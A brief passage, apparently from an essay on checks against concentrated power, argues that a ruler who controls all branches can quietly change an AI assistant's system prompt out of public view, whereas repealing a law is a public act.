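None of this helps much if one person controls the executive, the legislature and the courts. That person can repeal a waiting period, appoint a loyal second signatory, and use agents that follow whatever the law now says. But repealing a law is at least a public act, which opponents and officials can notice. A ruler who only has to change an assistant's system prompt can change it without anyone outside the office finding out.
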